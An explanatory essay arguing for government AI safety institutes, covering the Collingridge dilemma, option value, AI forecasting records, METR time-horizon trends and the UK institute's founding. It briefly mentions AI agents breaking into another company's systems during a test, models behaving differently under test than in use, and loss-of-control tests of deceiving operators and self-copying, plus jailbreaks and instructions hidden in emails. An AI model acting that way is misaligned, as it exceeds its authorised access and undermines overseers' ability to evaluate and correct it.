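# Preventing Future Harms from Rapidly Advancing AI: The Case for Government Safety Institutions

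## The argument for a public body that acts before harm occurs

Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to study the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. These bodies test models, advise ministers, write guidance and, in the European case, enforce law. Their founders broadly agreed that AI capabilities advance quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, that some of the resulting harms could be grave, and that it is too late for a government to start learning about a capability after it has hurt people. Britain's institute took "minimising surprise" as its mission.

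The argument is older than government AI safety institutions. It draws on a 1974 paper in environmental economics, a 1980 book on the control of technology, and proposals that academics and AI company staff published in 2021 and 2023. Many critics accept some steps of the argument and reject others, so the steps need to be considered separately.

### The terms and the kinds of body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system drops out of the category as better ones appear. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term more narrowly, for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that *could* pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" so that some rules would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They conceded that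 their definition was too loose to put into law.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can stop it from doing. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to the risk that people could already pose without the model. A chatbot that explains how a weapon works adds little risk if people can find an equally good explanation in their local library.

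Lead time, the interval between when a government learns of a dangerous capability and when that capability can cause harm, can be very short. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. LLaMA was not considered a threat to public safety, but an official who learned of it from the announcement would have had only a few days to prepare before the weights spread.

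"Government safety institution" is an umbrella term for bodies that do different jobs. A testing institute evaluates models and does research, but usually has no power to approve or block a release. A standards body describes careful practice, which companies may follow or ignore unless a law requires them to comply. A regulator has legal power to demand information, inspect, fine and, in the strictest version, withhold a licence. An incident investigator works out what happened in an accident or a near miss and publishes recommendations, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air crashes, so it can prevent only later accidents. A temporary task force is a small team with a narrow assignment and an end date, often with borrowed staff, and a government can assemble one far faster than it can pass a law.

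Existing bodies combine these jobs, but an argument for one does not necessarily support another. Evidence that officials lacked information supports creating a testing institute, though a licensing requirement needs much more justification.

### Six premises

Spelled out, the case runs like this:

1. Capabilities advance faster than law and administration adapt.
2. Some advances are hard to foresee.
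3. Some harms are too severe or irreversible to correct afterwards.
4. Developers alone lack the incentive, the independence or the classified knowledge to protect the public.
5. A technically staffed public body can gain lead time.
6. Government will use that lead time.

Premises 1 to 3, on speed, foresight and irreversible harm, are reasons to prepare, but someone could accept all three and still leave that work to companies, universities or insurers. Premise 4 introduces the role of the state. Premises 5 and 6 are empirical claims about how institutions perform, and they could be false even if the earlier premises are true. A public body may not learn what it needs to in time, or ministers may not act on what it learns.

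### Speed and the Collingridge dilemma

The usual source for premise 1 is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that society can still steer a technology early in its life, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes the short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The International AI Safety Report later used the term "evidence dilemma" for a similar choice, between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

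Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma were mostly ways to stay able to change course after being wrong, which is closer to what critics of prediction now call resilience than to better forecasting. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list these remedies: keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake and decisions that are easy to correct, managing entrenchment, and making experts less dogmatic. They complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. A body that spots dangers early would ease the shortage of knowledge in Collingridge's dilemma but not the shortage of control.

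The dilemma is not inevitable. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies managed many risks well. In some cases the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as when a new factory's emissions involved chemistry that was already understood. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but technically competent organisations ran them, engineers could build in redundant safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Parson puts AI among the hard cases because it is diffuse and loosely defined, and because its effects depend on how people choose to use it.

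That classification fits AI in general better than frontier AI, which arguably changes type when it is released. Before release, a few companies hold the model and a government can locate them, but afterward the model spreads with its users. If that is right, control is easiest just before release, and the government needs the relevant knowledge by then.

As an illustration of the mismatch in speed, if a capability measure doubles every 8 months and a law takes 24 months to go from proposal to taking effect, the measure grows 8-fold in that time. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows 64-fold. In general, the growth is 2 raised to the power of (length of the process ÷ doubling time), so shortening the process helps a great deal. With a 4-month doubling time, cutting the process to 12 months would reduce the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold.

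This calculation assumes that growth remains exponential at a steady rate, that the law stays tied to the systems that existed when it was drafted, and that the measure tracks something legislators should care about. A 64-fold rise in a test score does not imply a 64-fold rise in danger, and the danger may not have changed at all. A legislature can also weaken the effect by writing a general duty and letting officials update the details. This supports delegating to some competent body, but not yet to any particular kind.

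In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, applied the argument from speed to AI. They wrote that technical progress had surprised governments, which lacked the tools to intervene in time. Their examples were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that radicalise people. Their argument, made two years before governments began founding safety institutes, did not rely on catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths or lost control over AI.

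### How foreseeable the advances are

Rapid progress can be predictable. Computer chips improved very fast for decades at a rate that planners could predict, and Whittlestone and Clark thought much of AI would turn out similar. The systems causing problems in 2021 had been in research for well over a decade, so governments could have anticipated them. "Scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, gave at least a rough idea of how systems that nobody had built yet would perform.

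Anderljung and colleagues instead organised their case around three problems, one of which, the unexpected capabilities problem, corresponds to premise 2. They observed that a model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computing power, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledged that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real.

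Their better evidence concerns what happens after release, and it does not depend on that dispute. Customers fine-tune a model on their own data, users discover that asking it to reason step by step makes it better at solving problems, or someone connects it to a search engine or a calculator. Each of these makes the deployed system more capable than the one the developer tested, even if the underlying model has hardly changed. Weaknesses also surface late. Years after GPT-3 first went into use, one person found that a single nonsense word made it malfunction.

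The two papers are in tension here, and the case for a public body depends on a position between them. If dangerous abilities appeared without warning, testing would leave no time to respond and premise 5 would fail. If published research predicted them all, it would be enough for a few officials to read it. The argument requires abilities that are hard to foresee without access to the model but detectable through close examination before release. That seems plausible for many capabilities, but it is a narrower claim than "AI is unpredictable", and it does not cover abilities that emerge only when millions of users start experimenting.

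### Irreversible harm, and irreversible policy

Courts and compensation may be enough where a government can put a harm right afterwards. Premise 3 is that they are not enough for some AI harms, and the other two problems in Anderljung and colleagues explain why. The deployment safety problem is that people can get around a model's safeguards. Users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and attackers hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Other groups also catch up. Outside researchers needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind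 had a stronger language model than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced.

So the way a model is released partly determines whether a mistake can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but once other people have copied the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why a decision should depend on whether it can be reversed. The paper considers wild land that could be developed now or later. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves the choice open. The land's future value is uncertain, but people will learn more about it. The paper shows that a planner who takes this learning into account should be slower to develop than one who ignores it. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term "quasi-option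 value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing a piece of land yields 10 in each of two periods. Preserving it yields 8 in the first period and, in the second, either 20 or nothing with equal odds. Developing at once yields 20 in total, while preserving throughout yields 18 on average, so a planner who ignores learning develops the land. But a planner who preserves it for one period, learns what preservation will yield in the second, and then chooses will get 8 plus either 20 from keeping it or 10 from developing it, which averages 23. The quasi-option value is 5, the difference between 23 and 18.

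The planner in this example cares only about average outcomes. The result depends on an irreversible step, uncertainty about its consequences, and a prospect of learning more, not on the possibility of disaster. For AI, this is a decent argument for holding back the weights of a powerful new model until competent people have tested it, even if the worst plausible outcome falls well short of catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for a delay during which nobody does any research.

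The same logic also counts against hasty policy. The OECD points out that benefit streams and policy costs may both be irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment, where a firm that cannot recover the money it invests in a plant has reason to wait for better information. A licensing regime can be similarly hard to undo. The agency hires staff, companies build departments to satisfy it, and established firms may find that it keeps newcomers out. Interests then form around the rule just as they form around a technology. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that acting too early risks "ossification" and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. The loss of benefits can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies while a useful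 system waits for approval.

Option value therefore makes the decision whether to act depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. It favours steps that a government can reverse, such as a task force with an end date, an institute without powers, or a reporting duty that lapses unless the legislature renews it. Requiring a licence to develop models would be much harder to reverse. Drawing on the history of regulation, Parson similarly concludes that if society must sometimes control a technology before understanding it, officials must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn. He acknowledges that this would give technical experts more authority and elected legislatures less.

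### Why the job might not stay with developers

Developers know their systems best and could prepare for harms themselves. Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but think it is unlikely to be enough. The incentive problem is an ordinary externality, because the company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Whittlestone and Clark worry more about independence, and expect industry to capture the standards and judge its own work unless government is actively involved. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adds that frontier risks are inherently difficult to assess and that developers do not follow best practice in risk governance.

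The remedy in that last title, though, is internal to the company. Poor risk management at developers is a reason to improve it, and private auditors might supply some of the independence that developers lack. Outsiders without official status have done useful work of this kind. In 2018 the "Gender Shades" project, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response.

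Classified knowledge is the part of premise 4 that private arrangements are least able to replace. Whittlestone and Clark note that some security monitoring relies on data only governments hold. To judge whether a model gives real help in making a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and states keep much of that secret for good reason. Only a state can also compel an unwilling company to give testers access. Premise 4 is therefore strong for weapons and serious cyberattacks, but much weaker for bias or ordinary product faults.

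Employees of AI companies helped make this case. Clark worked for one, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributing did not imply endorsing every claim. Their involvement may make the case more credible, since they were asking for oversight of their own industry, but it may also have been an early attempt by established companies to shape the rules.

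### Gaining lead time and using it

Whittlestone and Clark gave the most concrete early account of what the body would do. It would measure, gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitor, repeating the measurements over time to detect changes. It would follow benchmark results, research papers, the computing power behind new systems and reports of harm from systems already in use. They wanted government to do the core of this work itself, so that the measurements would suit policy decisions and the civil service would gain people able to understand the technology. They wanted continuous audits modeled on work that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2019, which evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities.

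The proposed body would have examined only what was commercially available and, according to a footnote, sought no more information from companies than a standard customer could expect. This suits the harms it was meant to address, which build up after a product goes on sale, but it gives little lead time against a capability that is dangerous on the day of release. That limitation led to later interest in pre-deployment access, where a developer lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed.

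A public body with access to a model may still not learn everything it can do. The same paper concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible because a general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks, and they note that models can behave differently under test and in use. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, that is strong evidence that it can, but if they fail, the model may be safe or they may not have tried the right thing. These papers make it reasonable to think that a public body could gain lead time, but they do not show one doing so.

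Premise 6 gets the least attention. Whittlestone and Clark did see that a measurement body could naturally fail because it "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They suggested starting with small pilot projects that answer questions officials have already asked. Anderljung and colleagues propose deciding in advance what each test result should trigger. A model with no sign of severe risk is released without extra restrictions. If testers remain notably uncertain about a model, it is released under close monitoring for perhaps a year. A model with severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce is not released. They would enforce such standards through a supervisory authority that can issue fines and, for the highest-risk activities only, through licensing. Without some arrangement like this, the response to a warning depends on whoever is in office, and they may have other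 priorities.

Another illustration shows how much depends on these last steps. Suppose a body costs £50 million a year and the harm it aims to prevent would cost £50 billion. Since £50 million is a thousandth of £50 billion, the body breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points, which sounds easy.

The calculation includes only the body's own budget. If testing also costs developers and their customers £450 million a year in delay and paperwork, the necessary reduction in risk rises tenfold, to one percentage point. The calculation also values a small chance of a huge loss at its average, which people who dread ruin would consider too low. It requires a known probability, and nobody knows the probability of an event without precedent. Even a reduction of 0.1 percentage point can be a large share of a small risk, since the body would have to prevent one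 such disaster in ten if the yearly probability was 1 per cent to begin with, and all of them if it was 0.1 per cent.

In the 1 per cent case, if the body gets a warning in time for half of the disasters and the government acts on half of those warnings, the action has to work four times in ten for the body to pay for itself. If the government acts on only one warning in ten, even action that always works would prevent only one disaster in twenty, and the body would cost more than it saves.

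## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Premise 2 is that some advances in AI are hard to foresee. Since 2021, enough people have published and graded numerical forecasts that the premise no longer has to rest on anecdotes.

Forecasters can misjudge how capable AI will be by a certain date, when it will reach a certain level, or which abilities and behaviours will appear. The first two errors are often the same mistake measured in different units. In 2021 professional forecasters expected AI to score just over 50 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems in 2025, but it reached that score in June 2022. Officials should probably care more about the three-year error than the error in percentage points, because they plan by the calendar. Unforeseen abilities and behaviours are harder for them to deal with, because there is no forecast to revise if nobody thought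 to ask about them.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, contrasted a model's predictable overall error with its less predictable abilities a year before Anderljung and colleagues did. The paper argues that the predictable gains encourage companies to build the next model quickly, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when they deploy it.

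Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called the abrupt cases "emergent" abilities, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers scored the tests.

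Suppose an answer requires ten correct steps in a row, and a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent over three generations. If the steps are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. Someone tracking only whole answers would have been surprised by the ability, but could have seen it coming by tracking the individual steps.

Later work suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task. To solve it at a given difficulty, a transformer (the usual design for language models) needs a minimum number of layers. A network with fewer layers cannot represent the solution, so better scoring cannot reveal gradual progress toward it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes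 that smoother metrics remove some discontinuities while others persist. For instance, when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, some runs can acquire an ability while others do not. The average over many runs then looks gradual even though individual runs change abruptly.

This dispute matters less to a government than it did to the researchers. A piece of attack code either works or fails, so an all-or-nothing score often reflects the harm more closely. A smoother measure gives early warning only if someone chose it and applied it to earlier models. That is a decent reason to run detailed tests on each new model, though testers would still have to guess which abilities to break into steps.

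### The record so far

The best-known test of AI forecasting began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released a mathematics benchmark called MATH, had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for June 2022, but the result was 50.3 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They had considered scores as high as these very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on the one robustness benchmark, which tests whether a classifier still works when an attacker alters images to fool it.

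Some of the miss on MATH was bad luck, since the record score came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

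Forecasts for the next year were better. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent, close to what both Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had predicted. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. In 2022 Steinhardt had thought that AI experts were even worse at predicting than the forecasters, but he was relying on hallway conversations. When experts made formal predictions with a little money at stake, they did fairly well and beat the "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other subjects. So people may have been surprised in 2022 partly because they hadn't thought very hard about the question.

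Even formal expert forecasts can be far off. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one problem set shortly after the survey closed, almost five years early. However, a reader pointed out under the post that the set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

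Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the broadest comparison. It covers a survey of 421 people, many of whom were early in their AI careers and expected very powerful AI soon. The table shows some of their forecasts alongside the others. It also includes two forecasts from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared with what happened.

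| Who forecast | When | What | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, in *AI forecasting one year in* | Aug–Sept 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| The same | Aug–Sept 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Too low |
| Steinhardt, in *AI forecasting two years in* | July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Median slightly above the outcome | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
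| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| The same | April 2025 | Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly too low |
| Epoch AI survey respondents | Around the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| The same | Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
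| The same | Around the start of 2025 | Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| The same | Around the start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| The same | Around the start of 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |

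These rows are not a random sample, because forecasters pick questions that seem interesting and dramatic misses attract more attention than dull successes. Still, large errors in forecasts of capabilities are more often too low than too high, and one of them concerns hacking. Some who underestimated scores on Cybench thought the tasks would be hard, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. Britain's institute has likewise had to revise its estimate of how quickly AI cyber skills are improving.

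The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30 per cent chance, and it happened. Events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often, so this outcome alone is weak evidence that the forecast was poor. But many forecasters focused on the wrong kind of ability. They argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly novel threat, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. Giving meaningful help to people with only basic training was enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "high", and they did not expect models to do that.

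### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Many forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another was that one of OpenAI's reasoning models had a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2025.

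AI 2027 is a more useful case because it made many checkable predictions. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, found in early 2026 that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Weighting every prediction equally gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but nearly half the predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

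The overall timeline in AI 2027 was similar to the median expectation of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It is therefore fair to count the slippage against the team, although a scenario is not quite a forecast, since each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Kokotajlo had also written a scenario in 2021 that got much of the general picture right and some dates wrong. For example, he expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by another co-author of the later scenario.

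Between 2025 and July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus pushed back their predicted date for "weakly general AI". The question is still open, but the change suggests that some of them had expected this level of AI too early.

The broad trend has also been quite regular. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Extending that trend in a straight line could have given a good estimate of the next year's best score. This fits the argument of Ganguli and colleagues, because an average over many tests can rise steadily while individual abilities arrive years earlier or later than forecast.

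### Time horizons and their limits

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the most influential trend line for AI progress. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

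These horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every four months in the version that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. Even specialists have underestimated this growth. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, predicted the end-of-2026 horizon in mid-January. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her prediction already seemed clearly too low.

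METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal distances on METR's chart also do not represent equal advances. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

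Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR (2026) added tasks in January, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another update in November that included longer and more open-ended work. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Gains continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

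Real work also appears to be harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and AI 2027 badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a good case about current ability, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow progress. He also used little data from Anthropic, which produced the most surprising result of the autumn.

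### Progress inside the companies

In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October, to AI helping with the research.

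If that is right, people may be working much faster than the headline figure suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so improvements in methods would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times, and she raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. She acknowledges that the model is rough, but if the gains compound, extending a straight line through past scores will no longer give accurate forecasts.

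Outsiders had trouble seeing this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration plain. Zvi says METR's own team had not expected it, but he was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also puts progress several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that its own writers had judged too fast at the start of the year. The two assessments use different measures, but they show how quickly a forecast can go from seeming too fast to seeming too slow. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts how the AI Futures Project and other forecasters soon revised their dates.

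A serious weakness of the finding is that outsiders cannot properly check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also covers only one company. One test will be whether Epoch's public index starts to rise faster once models like these are on sale.

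### Why errors in both directions matter

The record supports a modest version of premise 2. Broad progress has been fairly predictable, but particular abilities, including some relevant to weapons and hacking, have arrived years before good forecasters expected them. AI systems' behaviour is even harder to forecast. Predictions of benchmark scores would not have prepared an official for July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

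A forecast that is too low leaves a government without a plan when the capability arrives, while one that is too high can lead it to adopt rules that are hard to undo or damage the credibility officials need for their next warning. Nobody knows in advance which way the current forecast is wrong, so it helps to measure often and correct early. A test result exceeded the experts' estimate for LiveCodeBench Pro after only a few weeks. A ministry that had built the same estimate into a five-year plan might have kept using it for much longer.

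But private groups produced nearly all of this evidence, usually from public models, and a government could read their work for free. The record supports frequent measurement more strongly than it supports measurement by the state. The case for a public body is better where companies hold the important data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of AI progress from outside. METR saw Anthropic's data because the company invited it to, and a company with worse news might not invite anyone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk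 from them was low.

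## Britain's institute: its founding case and its testing record

Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier AI, and the institute has now published enough results to check premise 5, that a public body can gain lead time. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. In November 2023, the week that governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, ministers made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explained their reasons.

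### The founding paper

In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked Americans in 1957 because a rival country had launched it before they could launch their own. In her comparison, people were surprised by the progress of a technology they had built themselves, not by a rival's. The institute's mission was therefore to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

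The analogy doesn't fully support testing as a remedy, because part of the surprise about ChatGPT was how many people started using it. Testing the model in advance would have shown officials what it could write but not how popular it would be. The department also didn't say how to measure surprise, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether the institute has reduced it.

The paper touches on all six premises but supports some far better than others. On speed, the department wrote that the ability to develop powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe". On foresight, it called progress unpredictable and warned that abilities relevant to loss of control might emerge unexpectedly. It was more careful about irreversible harm, attributing the fear of permanent loss of control to "some experts", and Donelan acknowledged that some of the risks were contentious. The paper also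 listed cyberattacks, disinformation, help with chemical weapons and chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions, so its case did not rest only on catastrophe.

Much of the argument concerns premise 4, why developers should not do this work alone. The department gave three main reasons:

- Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality or consistency.
- Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results. A public body could test models without commercial pressure.
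- Some tests require very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments have.

Only the last of these requires a state, since an industry association could write a common standard and private auditors could provide some independence. The department added that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell each other. A government institute could act as a trusted intermediary, passing one company's warning to the others without exposing its secrets.

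The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and help companies, governments, academics and the public exchange information. Evaluation would provide the lead time that premise 5 requires, and information exchange would get warnings to people able to act on them. The department included research because it doubted that evaluations alone could ever be enough, and because it wanted the institute to take up promising work that companies and universities had neglected.

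Evaluations would initially cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities that help attackers as well as legitimate users, for example in hacking, biology, chemistry and persuasion.
- **Societal impacts**, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security**, or how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone attacks them.
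- **Loss of control**, including the ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself without help, and to adapt when people try to intervene.

The department also said the institute would not regulate, label any system "safe", or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. This was sensible, because tests can miss a dangerous ability, and an official certificate could then give false comfort.

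But the refusal also leaves little support for premise 6, that government will use its lead time. Anderljung and colleagues wanted officials to decide in advance what action each test result would trigger, but under the founding paper no result triggers any action. The department expected better information to improve decisions in government and industry, and hoped companies would respond when the institute identified a risk.

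The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. This condition is a normal precaution with public funds, but it gives the institute a mild incentive to keep finding risks.

### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

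Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the original aim to "explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to losing control of AI completely. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

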